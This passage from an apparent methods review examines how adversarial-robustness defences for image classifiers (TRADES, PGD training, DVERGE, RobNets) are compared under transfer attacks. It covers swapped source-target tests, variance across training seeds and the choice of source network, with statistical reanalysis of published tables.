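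After the swap, the attacks were strong enough to allow a more informative comparison. Accuracy fell by 19.49 points for the PGD-trained network and 18.50 for the TRADES network, so subtracting the lead in clean accuracy leaves 0.99 points of the 4.14-point gap. Whether 0.99 points is more than noise depends on how the adjustment works. If the attacks never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the PGD-trained network lost 1,949 images it had classified correctly and the TRADES network lost 1,850. The unpaired z for the difference is 1.8, which is not significant at the 5% level. A paired test would find the difference significant at that level if no more than 2,551 images were lost by only one of the networks.

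Dong and colleagues instead define attack success as the share of images the network got right before the attack that it then got wrong. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 22.8% of the PGD-trained network's 8,549 correct images and 20.9% of the TRADES network's 8,864. The gap is now 1.9 points, with an unpaired z of 3.1. Comparing the drops by subtraction puts TRADES at a disadvantage, because a network with more correct answers can lose more of them. Dividing each drop by the network's original accuracy accounts for this, but each success rate then refers to a different set of images.

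A cleaner comparison would count only the images that both networks classify correctly before the attack, but this requires per-image results. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Yu and colleagues released is the one with a clean accuracy of 84.92%, so running it would not recover those results for the black-box comparison.

Adjusting for clean accuracy isn't always right. Someone choosing which of these networks to deploy would want the one that gets more images right under attack, whatever the reason. Ranking networks by their drop alone can also give absurd results. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error but is wrong on half the images. The adjustment is useful when the claim is that a defence resists attacks better, rather than that it classifies better in general.

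Adjusting for clean accuracy sometimes strengthens the case for a defence. Dong and colleagues' benchmark contains another swap between a PGD-trained network and a TRADES network, in which the TRADES network had the lower clean accuracy, 84.9% against 87.3%. Under BIM, the TRADES network was 72.2% accurate and the PGD-trained network 70.2%. Their accuracy fell by 12.7 and 17.1 points respectively, so the TRADES network's lead grows from 2 points to 4.4 when the drops are compared. Clean accuracy can't explain this lead, though source strength still could.

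### One gap and two claims

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their black-box tables that their networks were more robust than the PGD-trained ones, and that they made stronger adversarial examples than either undefended or PGD-trained networks did.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives good evidence that the TRADES network was a stronger attack source than the undefended one, at least against a defended target. The PGD-trained network kept 84.39% accuracy under attack from the undefended source and 66.00% under attack from the TRADES network. The target was the same both times, so its robustness can't explain the difference.

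No such test compares the TRADES and PGD-trained networks as sources. Each served as a source only against the other, so the evidence is the pair of figures, 66.00% and 70.14%, that Zhang and colleagues used to argue that TRADES was more robust. In the notation above, those figures give R + S = 4.14 if the interactions cancel, so each point attributed to source strength is one point less for robustness.

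Here are three ways to divide the gap, none of which the tables can rule out:

| Robustness difference, R | Source difference, S | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14 | 0 | The two networks are equally strong sources |
| 3.21 | 0.93 | The undefended source measured R correctly |
| 0 | 4.14 | The common-source gap comes entirely from interaction |

The middle row is the most natural reading because it uses all the results, but the evidence for a difference in source strength is weak. The 0.93 is the difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error, and its standard error would be about 0.8 points if all four accuracies were independent. The 3.21 points also include the lead on clean images, so this reading supports "more accurate under attack" better than "harder to attack".

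There is some outside evidence that TRADES networks are strong sources. On the code page, Zhang and colleagues report that an attack transferred from a TRADES network won the targeted-attack track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The contest used different images and tested the attack against other teams' entries, so the result doesn't give a value for S, but it makes it harder to assume that S is zero.

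The own-copy cells, where each network is attacked from a copy of itself, would settle the division for these networks. Mądry and colleagues published one such figure for their own network, the 64.2% described earlier, but it can't be used directly here because the network and the number of attack steps were different. There is no matching figure for a TRADES network.

A similar mismatch can arise when readers compare these results with white-box ones. In Zhang and colleagues' main white-box comparison, TRADES scored 56.61% and PGD training 47.04%, a lead of 9.57 points. Those scores come from the TRADES network with a weight of 6 and a PGD-trained network with 87.30% clean accuracy, neither of which is in the CIFAR-10 black-box table. Under the same white-box attack, the TRADES network in that table scored 49.14% and the PGD-trained one 47.66%, a lead of only 1.48 points.

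The PGD-trained network with 87.30% clean accuracy would also have been a stronger baseline in the black-box test. Its clean accuracy is 1.34 points below that of the TRADES network, compared with 3.15 points for the network that Zhang and colleagues used. If attacks from the undefended source had also lowered its accuracy by about one point, the common-source gap would have shrunk by more than half.

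### What the swap is good for

A swap needs only the two networks being compared and two runs of the attack. A two-by-two table would also require training two more defended networks, and adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. A group that has already used its computing budget on the defences can therefore run a swap with little extra computation.

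Swapping source and target also guarantees that each defence faces a defended source, which many evaluations leave out. Carlini and colleagues recommend including a strong adversarially trained network among the sources. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks on 181 networks and found that relying on undefended sources can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, even its least effective defended source lowered accuracy by 4.61 points more, on average, than the undefended ones did. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) compared methods that retrain the source, and attributes the best result against three adversarially trained targets to a source that was also adversarially trained.

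In the TRADES comparison, only the attacks that swapped source and target between the two adversarially trained networks caused enough errors on CIFAR-10 to reveal a difference in resistance. Dong and colleagues chose this pairing because examples from the other networks rarely transferred to either one.

What we can conclude from a swap depends on what else we know about the sources. If B wins and other tests show that B is the weaker source, then S is negative, and B's advantage in robustness should be larger than the swapped gap. If B is the stronger source, the gap overstates its advantage. An easy way to find out which source is stronger is to attack a third network from both A and B. Zhang and colleagues already had an undefended network they could have used as the target, although a defended one would have been better because the type of target strongly affects which source does well.

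Agreement between a swap and a common-source comparison is also some evidence of a real difference, because the two tend to go wrong for different reasons. A difference in source strength can distort only the swap, and an undefended source that happens to suit one target can distort only the common-source comparison. But both use the same two target networks, and therefore the same clean accuracies. In both of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, the TRADES network is more accurate under transfer attack. After adjustment for clean accuracy, the common-source comparison is close to a tie, and only the swap still favours TRADES.

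Query attacks that use no source network provide a further check. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the TRADES network beat the PGD-trained one under all three score-based query attacks, by 1.2, 3.8 and 7.2 points. It also won all four of the benchmark's swapped comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.3 points, despite its lower clean accuracy. The 0.5-point lead would be weak evidence by itself, with an unpaired z of 0.8, but the query results make it unlikely that source strength alone explains the TRADES network's lead over the PGD-trained one.

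## How much robust accuracy changes when a defence is retrained

The TRADES comparison used one trained network per recipe, so it cannot show how a second TRADES network trained with a new seed would have scored. Measuring this requires training several copies, attacking them all in the same way and seeing how much their accuracies vary. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and researchers who do this typically train only three or five copies.

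### Repeated runs of one recipe

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, introduced ADR, which replaces all-or-nothing training labels with softer ones based on a running average of the network. They trained five networks with ADR and five with plain adversarial training. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy ranged from 52.28% to 52.80% for the plain networks and from 54.73% to 55.13% for the ADR networks. The worst ADR run was almost two points more accurate than the best plain run.

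The scatter was smaller still in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022), where three runs of each of two defences differed by at most 0.14 points. One defence, ACAT, saves time by using only two attack steps in training, with a limit ε that grows during training. The other, DAJAT, adds strongly altered copies of the training images. Addepalli and colleagues left out weight averaging, which steadies training, to show how much the basic methods vary.

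Robust accuracy varied more between training runs under sparse attacks, which may change a few pixels by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained four defences with three seeds each and reported spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points. They call these figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are variances, the standard deviations are about 0.4 to 0.8 points. The greater variation fits their finding that the loss surface is much rougher under sparse attack, so a small change in the weights can change the loss abruptly.

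The original TRADES experiments give a ± value for each of ten weights without defining it or stating the number of runs, but the values are enough to work out both. Accuracy on MNIST's 10,000 test images moves in steps of 0.01 points, and the ± values for clean accuracy include 0.0082, 0.0094 and 0.0141. These are the standard deviations (dividing by the number of runs) of three runs whose scores differ by 0, 1 and 2 images; by 0, 0 and 2; and by 0, 0 and 3. Repeating an attack on one network would not change its clean accuracy, so the three runs are almost certainly three trained networks.

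Wherever the published figures allow it, the table uses the usual estimate of standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs. Addepalli and colleagues used this estimate. Wu, Wang and Chen did not, so their published standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points become 0.20 and 0.14. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18, and every row is for CIFAR-10 except one, a defence for unbalanced training data tested on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

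| Defence | Attack | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.60% | 0.20 |
| ADR | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 54.91% | 0.14 |
| ACAT | GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | 3 | 50.07% | 0.06 |
| DAJAT | GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | 3 | 51.45% | 0.07 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | PGD, 20 steps | 3 | 44.68% | 0.38 |
| TRADES, weight 2 | PGD, 20 steps | 3 | 48.22% | 0.09 |
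| TRADES, weight 0.1 | PGD, 20 steps | 3 | 26.53% | 1.43 |
| Sparse defence, 20-step training | Sparse-AutoAttack | 3 | 61.2% | 0.2 |
| Sparse TRADES, 20-step training | Sparse-AutoAttack | 3 | 65.5% | 0.7 |
| Defence for unbalanced data | PGD, 20 steps | 5 | 22.31% | 0.16 |

Three runs are too few to measure a spread well. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for ACAT's spread of 0.06 points runs from 0.03 to 0.38. The difference between spreads of 0.09 and 0.38 for two TRADES settings could also be chance. Wu, Wang and Chen take ADR's smaller spread as a sign of greater stability, but the ratio of the two variances is only about 2, and with five runs each it would have to be 9.6 to be significant at the 5% level.

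A small sample of training runs can also miss rare failures, such as a TRADES run that ends in gradient masking. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will fail.

When training stops can matter far more than the seed, because robust accuracy often peaks and then declines as training continues. In Wu, Wang and Chen's main results, a plain adversarially trained network had 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.19% at the end of training. That 5.6-point drop is more than 25 times the spread between seeds, so two groups that use different stopping rules are in effect testing different training recipes.

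### Comparing the means of two defences

Suppose a researcher trains each defence k times and finds standard deviations of $s_A$ and $s_B$. The two-sample t-test divides the difference between the mean accuracies by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_A - \bar a_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/k}}$$

With three runs each, t has to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The threshold is higher than the familiar 1.96 because the test has to allow for how poorly a few runs measure the spread. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the standard error is 0.16 points and the gap must exceed 0.45. The table gives the smallest significant gap for other cases:

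| Runs per defence | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 0.45 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 0.29 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 0.19 points | 0.7 points |

ADR's lead of 2.31 points easily passes the significance test, with a standard error of 0.11, a t of about 21 and a 95% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the fluctuation between seeds does not outweigh the gains they report for sparse defences. That holds for 20-step sparse TRADES, which leads their best single-step defence by 2.5 points, with a t of 4.4. But the other version of the single-step defence beats the ordinary 20-step sparse defence by only 0.9 points, and it would need a lead of about 1.0 to pass.

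The comparison is weaker when only the new defence is retrained. The defence for unbalanced data averaged 22.31% over five runs, and its closest rival scored 21.85% in a single run. If the rival's accuracy varies as much between runs, t is 2.7, slightly below the 2.8 needed for significance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rival's single run.

With only one run of each defence, a reader can't calculate a spread and has to use one from elsewhere. For the TRADES comparison, the nearest figure is the standard deviation of 0.38 points for TRADES with a weight of 1. If both recipes varied that much, the difference between two single networks would have a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The swapped gap of 4.14 points is more than seven times that, but the 0.99 points left after subtracting the lead in clean accuracy are less than twice that. This is a rough guide at best, because the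 0.38 comes from three runs of a smaller network under white-box attack, and retraining the sources would change the swapped gap too.

A t-test on runs also treats the test images as fixed. DAJAT's lead over ACAT is 1.39 points, with a margin of error of ±0.15 from the choice of seeds. If a typical pair of their networks disagreed on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, the margin from the choice of images would be about ±0.6. For defences this consistent across runs, testing on more images would reduce the overall uncertainty much more than adding runs would.

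### The very large spread in certified robustness

The most striking recent figure on seeds comes from a different measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program called a verifier can prove that no permitted change alters the network's label:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

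An attack can overstate robustness by missing a counterexample, and a verifier can understate it by failing to find a proof when no counterexample exists.

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, identical except for the seed, and ten more on photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost. None of the networks had any defence. For each one, they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also split the 100 images into two halves and calculated how closely the networks' scores on one half matched their scores on the other:

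| Data set | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
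| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

Ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached a set test accuracy (99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars). Even so, a spread of 28.9 points is far more than 100 images could produce by chance. If each image's result varied independently from seed to seed, the standard deviation could not exceed 5 points, and most of the Mars figures are close to that limit.

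Small differences in the ε that a verifier can certify can explain why networks of nearly equal accuracy differ so much in certified robustness. Suppose each image has a largest ε at which the verifier can still prove its label safe. Certified robustness is the share of images whose largest ε is above the limit being tested. On MNIST, these values are so close together that average certified robustness falls by 59 points as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008. A network whose values are all slightly lower than average therefore has much lower certified robustness. At that slope, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in ε, or 14% of the limit. On the Mars images, the same calculation gives a difference of about 17% of the limit at ε = 0.0006, but the curve is much flatter there, so the spread in certified robustness is only 5.9 points.

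The verifier's time limit probably adds to the effect. Images whose largest safe ε is close to the perturbation limit tend to be the hardest to settle, and a proof that takes six minutes counts as a failure.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers, published between 2019 and 2026, that claim improvements in certified robustness. None reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, always less than the largest standard deviation on either data set. In a chi-square test, the MNIST spread was significantly larger than all of these improvements. The Mars spread of 11.8 points was significantly larger than 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not 9.85 points (p = 0.17).

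Those papers can fairly be criticised for omitting intervals, but the comparison of sizes is weaker evidence against their results. The 11.8 is the largest of six Mars figures, which makes its p-value misleadingly low, and the other five are all below the improvements in five of the surveyed papers. The networks in those papers were also trained specifically to be certifiable, and may vary much less than undefended ones.

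The 28.9 points is also a poor error bar for accuracy under attack, because it describes undefended networks, tested on 100 images at the ε where their results change fastest. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD changes much more slowly with ε. In one set of three-network ensembles, white-box accuracy fell from 59.2% to 36.1% as ε doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. At that rate, a 14% difference in ε would change accuracy by about 5 points, but the repeated runs on CIFAR-10 mostly differ by only a few tenths of a point. Adversarially trained networks therefore seem to vary much less from seed to seed than Le and Cao's undefended ones.

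### Repeated runs under transfer attack

Nearly all of these repeated runs measure white-box accuracy. The sparse results come closest to measuring accuracy under a query attack, because Sparse-AutoAttack includes one. That query attack alone left a 20-step sparse TRADES network with 66.1% accuracy, and the full Sparse-AutoAttack left it with 65.5%, so the 0.7-point spread for this defence probably mostly reflects the query attack.

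There is very little evidence on how retraining changes robust accuracy under transfer attacks. The ensemble network is more robust than the single-step network in one of Na and colleagues' two grids and less robust in the other, but the grids differ in their sources as well as their targets, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the target's seed alone.

The most useful repeated runs come from DVERGE, a defence against transfer attacks that trains several small networks together so that they have different weaknesses. Its developers trained each ensemble three times on CIFAR-10 and published the average accuracies, but they showed the spreads only as error bars on graphs. A separate check of the attack's settings gives single results to set beside the averages, at ε = 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1:

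| Networks in ensemble | Average of three runs | Single result | Smallest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.0% | 53.2% | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 55.0% | 57.2% | 1.9 points |
| 8 | 65.0% | 63.6% | 1.2 points |

The last column assumes that the single result is one of the three averaged runs and that the test images were the same. If one run is 2.2 points above the average, the other two must be 1.1 points below it on average, which gives a standard deviation of at least 1.9 points. With that standard deviation and three runs per defence, a gap would have to exceed 4.3 points to be significant. DVERGE's lead over the next-best ensemble method without adversarial training was 11 points with three networks and 43 points with eight.

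The slope of the accuracy curve may again explain why the scatter is larger than for adversarial training. As ε rises from 0.02 to 0.04, transfer accuracy falls by 39 points for the three-network DVERGE ensemble and by 3.9 points for an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size. A small difference between seeds in the ε that a network can withstand would therefore change accuracy ten times as much for DVERGE. By this reasoning, adversarially trained networks should vary little under a weak transfer attack, perhaps about as much as their clean accuracy, which had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.20 points in the ADR, ACAT and DAJAT experiments. Those experiments did not test this prediction.

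### Choosing the best seed

Reporting only the best of several trained copies inflates a defence's score. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That adds 0.3 points when the standard deviation is 0.2 points, and 1.1 points when it is 0.7. A new defence reported as the best of ten runs can therefore outscore an equally good rival that was trained once.

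A paper's headline figures can come from the most or the least robust training run. The clean accuracies in Wu, Wang and Chen's main results match the first run of each method, which was the most robust of five for both methods. Both methods benefited, so the gap between them was almost the same for the first runs (2.33 points) as for the means (2.31 points). Addepalli and colleagues also used the first run of each defence in several of their comparisons, but for both defences it was the least robust of three.

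Whether a lucky seed is worth having depends on whether its luck carries over to new images. Part of a network's lead may be a real advantage on the whole population of images, with variance V across seeds, and the rest an accident of the test set, with variance U. On a second test set of the same size, the expected share of the lead that remains is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

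$$r = \frac{V}{V+U}$$

Le and Cao summarise two earlier studies that raised this question for ordinary accuracy. Picard (2021) trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a gap of 0.5 points between the best and the worst. Picard considered this gap a concern because researchers regard half a point on ImageNet as a significant improvement. The gap is also about what 50 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would produce. Jordan (2023) took networks trained with different seeds, scored each on two test sets, and found a correlation of only 0.031 between the scores. With that correlation, a network that leads by a full point on one set should lead by about 0.03 points on the other.

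We can use Le and Cao's correlations between halves to examine the same question for certified robustness. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966, as we would expect when differences between networks are much larger than the noise from 50 images. On the Mars images, the correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, but ten networks are too few to measure them precisely. The 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

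It is unknown whether retrained copies of a defence differ in robust accuracy on the whole population or only in their scores on the test set. A standard deviation of 0.2 points on 10,000 images is 20 images. Scores would vary by that much even among equally robust copies if two copies typically disagreed on about 800 images and each disagreement was equally likely to favour either one. The published runs give only total accuracies, so nobody can tell from them how many images the copies disagreed on.

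Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed after verification because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. They are right if the claim is about a method, or if the score comes from the same images used to choose the seed. But a company that wants one good network can reasonably train ten, choose the best on one set of images and measure its robust accuracy on another. If its lead on the first set was due to chance, most of that lead will disappear on the second.

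## How much the result depends on the source network

Retraining the source can change a black-box result, just as retraining the target can. Katzir and Elovici (2021) isolated this effect in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* by training 102 copies of VGG-19, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The copies had no defence and differed only in their random initial weights. They used two as sources and the other 100 as targets.

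For each of 100 test images, they built 100 adversarial examples on each source, using the same attack settings for both, and tried them all on every target. They counted how often matching examples from the two sources had the same outcome. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time in the untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as a success, and 82% in the targeted attack, where the target must give the same wrong label as the source. Most of this agreement came from shared failures. Without the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for the untargeted attack and 14% for the targeted one.

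### Disagreement on single images

Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot know in advance whether a particular example will work. This matters less when comparing defences, because the comparison uses an average. Their two untargeted percentages imply that, of every 100 outcomes, about 73 were failures with both sources, which they removed, 7 were other agreements and 20 were disagreements. If each source succeeded in 10 of those 20 cases, both would have the same success rate. A split of 11 to 9 would put them 2 percentage points apart, and a split of 20 to 0 would put them 20 points apart. The published heat maps don't give the two averages, so the actual difference is unknown.

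The average success rate may change with the source network. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, with one source, 36% of untargeted attacks succeeded. In the two-source experiment, the agreement figures imply an average of at most about 17%. Each experiment used its own random choice of 100 images, but that probably can't explain so large a difference. The 36% has a standard error of only about 4 points, even though the 10,000 examples carry little more information than 100 independent ones because examples built from the same image tended to succeed or fail together. The rest of the difference could come from the sources' seeds or from how the two experiments counted successes.

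The attack may also exaggerate the effect of the seed. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the source's decision boundary and ends just past it, so a slight shift in the boundary from one copy to the next can decide whether the example works. PGD with a fixed ε usually pushes an image further past the boundary, so two sources might agree more often under PGD. Katzir and Elovici did not test this or include any defended networks.

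In a common-source comparison, a new source seed changes the gap between two defences only if it affects the attack on one more than the attack on the other. Katzir and Elovici's experiment can't measure this difference between defences because all 100 of its targets came from the same recipe.

### Why transfer is asymmetric

In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, the damage from a transfer attack depends on the target's vulnerability (the size of its gradient, $g_T$) and on alignment (the cosine of the angle between $g_T$ and the source's gradient, $g_S$). With a limit on Euclidean distance, the cosine is also the share of a white-box attack's damage that the transfer attack achieves. They add a third quantity, the variability of the source's loss, $\ell_S$:

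$$\text{variability of the source} = \mathbb{E}_D[\ell_S^2] - \mathbb{E}_D[\ell_S]^2$$

A source network's variability is the variance of its loss across different training sets D. When it is high, an attack is likely to find a peak in the loss that exists only in that source. If the source and target are swapped, the vulnerability and the variability each come from the other network, so attacks between two networks can do more damage in one direction than the other, even though the cosine stays the same.

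With a limit on each pixel, the attack uses only the sign of the source's gradient, and the share of white-box damage can differ between the two directions:

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_S)^{\top} g_T}{\|g_T\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient. Take an image with two pixels, where network A's gradient is (3, −1) and network B's is (1, 1). The cosine between the gradients is 0.45 whichever network is the source. An attack built on B raises both pixels, which increases A's loss by (3 − 1)ε = 2ε, half of the 4ε from a white-box attack. An attack built on A, however, raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which changes B's loss by (1 − 1)ε = 0.

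To test the role of the source, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each of five learning algorithms, including a small neural network. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions, so the strongly regularised version has a smoother loss. They repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data and recorded which version of each algorithm was the better source.

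The binomial test treats the ten results as coin tosses. If the smoother source wins all ten, the two-sided p-value is 0.002. Nine wins give 0.02 and eight give 0.11. All five p-values for the digits were below 0.01, so the smoother source must have won all ten times in each comparison. In a second experiment, on detecting Android malware, three p-values were below 0.01 and the other two were 0.02, which means nine wins out of ten. The ten splits came from the same pool of data, so the results were not fully independent. The test also ignores the size of each win.

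The test for alignment was a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often chance produces an equally strong correlation. Pairs of networks with better-aligned gradients had significantly more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them did damage significantly closer to that of white-box attacks. However, many of the pairs share a source or a target, so a test that shuffled them all freely would overstate the evidence.

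These quantities can't replace a crossed comparison. Demontis and colleagues warn that vulnerability and variability can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their digit experiment, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to attack.

It is also unclear how far the advice to use a simple source applies to large networks. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tried 180 combinations of source and attack settings on commercial image services run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. Making the source deeper did not steadily help or hurt, and no source architecture was best overall. They say the result on depth contradicts Demontis and colleagues, but the two studies define complexity differently. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters because measuring the variability of the loss would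 have taken too much computation for their sources, and a deeper network could still have a more stable loss.

### Defended and undefended sources

The largest known differences between sources depend on whether the source was itself defended. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 71 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as sources, alongside undefended ones. The table gives the average number of accuracy points that targets lost under VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack that smooths its gradients to improve transfer:

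| Source | Loss on 12 undefended targets | Loss on 66 defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.57 | 3.40 |
| Least robust defended | 16.30 | 10.33 |
| Median defended | 23.84 | 17.19 |
| Most robust defended | 26.80 | 15.56 |

The median defended source did about five times as much damage to defended targets as the undefended one. On ImageNet, switching from an undefended source to a defended one increased the loss from 1.67 to 8.07 points.

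The choice among defended sources also matters, but a source's own robustness does not reliably predict how effective it will be. On CIFAR-10, the least robust of the three was the weakest source against defended targets under VNI-FGSM but the strongest under four of the other eight attacks. One of those four, LGV, continues training the source at a high learning rate before attacking, which may undo part of the source's defence.

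Fenaux and colleagues tested this further with ten more defended sources, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking. For each of the nine attacks, they calculated the correlation between the sources' white-box accuracy and the damage the sources' examples did to other defended networks. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. But ten sources are too few to rule out a relationship, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

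Their defended networks come from many research groups and differ from the undefended ones in other ways besides the defence. Awad and colleagues dealt with this by collecting 36 architectures, each with both ordinary and adversarial training. The resulting 72 networks would have given 5,184 pairings to test, so they chose eight sources and sixteen targets. The sources were small networks from four architecture families. Because the same architectures appear with both kinds of training, the 35-point difference they found between defended and undefended sources is much easier to attribute to adversarial training.

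Finding out whether a change of source alters the ranking of the defences requires the accuracy of every target under every source, not just averages over 66 targets.

### A source-by-target matrix

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, published such a matrix for CIFAR-10. They were looking for network architectures that become more robust under the same adversarial training, and called the ones they found RobNets. The matrix compares two RobNets with four established architectures. All six had PGD adversarial training, and the attack was PGD with 100 steps and ε = 8. Where source and target share an architecture, the source is an independent copy. Each row gives the accuracy, in per cent, that the six targets keep under attack from one source:

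| Source | ResNet-18 target | ResNet-50 target | WideResNet target | DenseNet target | RobNet-large target | RobNet-free target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 54.28 | 56.24 | 57.89 | 61.42 | 59.63 | 66.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.49 | 55.89 | 57.96 | 61.96 | 59.82 | 66.09 |
| WideResNet | 56.44 | 56.38 | 55.68 | 60.28 | 59.72 | 65.05 |
| DenseNet | 57.19 | 58.31 | 58.41 | 59.34 | 60.03 | 64.40 |
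| RobNet-large | 55.57 | 57.22 | 59.08 | 60.03 | 59.58 | 63.35 |
| RobNet-free | 59.37 | 60.19 | 60.74 | 59.96 | 60.73 | 63.17 |

RobNet-free is the most accurate target under attack from each of the six source networks, but the size of its lead depends on the source. It is 5.2 points ahead of the runner-up when the attack comes from ResNet-18 and 2.4 points ahead when it comes from a copy of itself.

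The order below first place depends on the source network. WideResNet comes last when the source is another WideResNet and second when the source is RobNet-free. DenseNet beats RobNet-large under four sources, by 0.45 to 2.14 points, and loses under the other two, by 0.69 and 0.77. If each accuracy comes from all 10,000 test images, the margin of error for an unpaired difference is about 1.4 points, so neither loss is significant by itself. Still, a test using only ResNet-50 as the source would have shown DenseNet clearly ahead of RobNet-large, while a test using only RobNet-free would have shown it slightly behind.

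For every target, the most damaging source is the one with the same architecture. If all six sources were equally likely to be strongest, this would happen by chance once in 46,656 matrices. The advantage over the next-best source is 2.2 points for WideResNet but only 0.05 to 0.62 points for the other targets. Sharing an architecture lowers accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than the additive model of source and target strength predicts. If a common source shares its architecture with one of the two defences being compared, the comparison is therefore slightly unfair to that defence.

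Guo and colleagues also conclude that RobNets produce stronger attacks than the other architectures. Their example is that RobNet-free's attack leaves ResNet-18 with 59.37% accuracy, while ResNet-18's attack leaves RobNet-free with 66.64%. In this swapped comparison, RobNet-free's attack looks strong only because ResNet-18 is a much easier target. The rest of the matrix contradicts the conclusion for RobNet-free, which is the weakest of the six sources against four of the six targets, including ResNet-18. The evidence is better for RobNet-large, since only WideResNet lowered average accuracy more.

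In the matrix, average accuracy ranges from 56.2% to 64.8% across the six targets, but only from 58.9% to 60.7% across the sources. These sources are unusually alike because they all had the same adversarial training. The matrix contains no undefended source. It also has only one trained network for each role, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the seed.

### Choosing a source at random

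With a more varied set of networks, the choice of source matters much more. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, used 48 ImageNet networks as both sources and targets, with 100 images that all of them classified correctly. Instead of fixing ε, they measured how far an image had to move in the direction chosen by the source before the target got it wrong. They compared this distance with those needed by white-box and query attacks:

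$$\hat T_{s,t}=\frac{\sum_j \big[d_{s,t}(j)-d_t^{\text{query}}(j)\big]}{\sum_j \big[d_t^{\text{white}}(j)-d_t^{\text{query}}(j)\big]}$$

Here $d_{s,t}(j)$ is the j-th smallest distance for source s and target t, and the other two terms are the corresponding distances for the best query and white-box attacks. A score of 1 means the transfer attack is as efficient as the white-box attack, 0 means it matches the query attack, and a negative score means it is worse than the query attack. Because each target has its own reference points, the score depends less on the target's robustness than a success rate does.

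The table gives average scores for three attacks designed to transfer well, leaving out sources that resemble the target:

| Attack | One random source | Best source for each image | Three random sources together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | −0.16 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| TAIG | −0.12 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| DWP | −0.72 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

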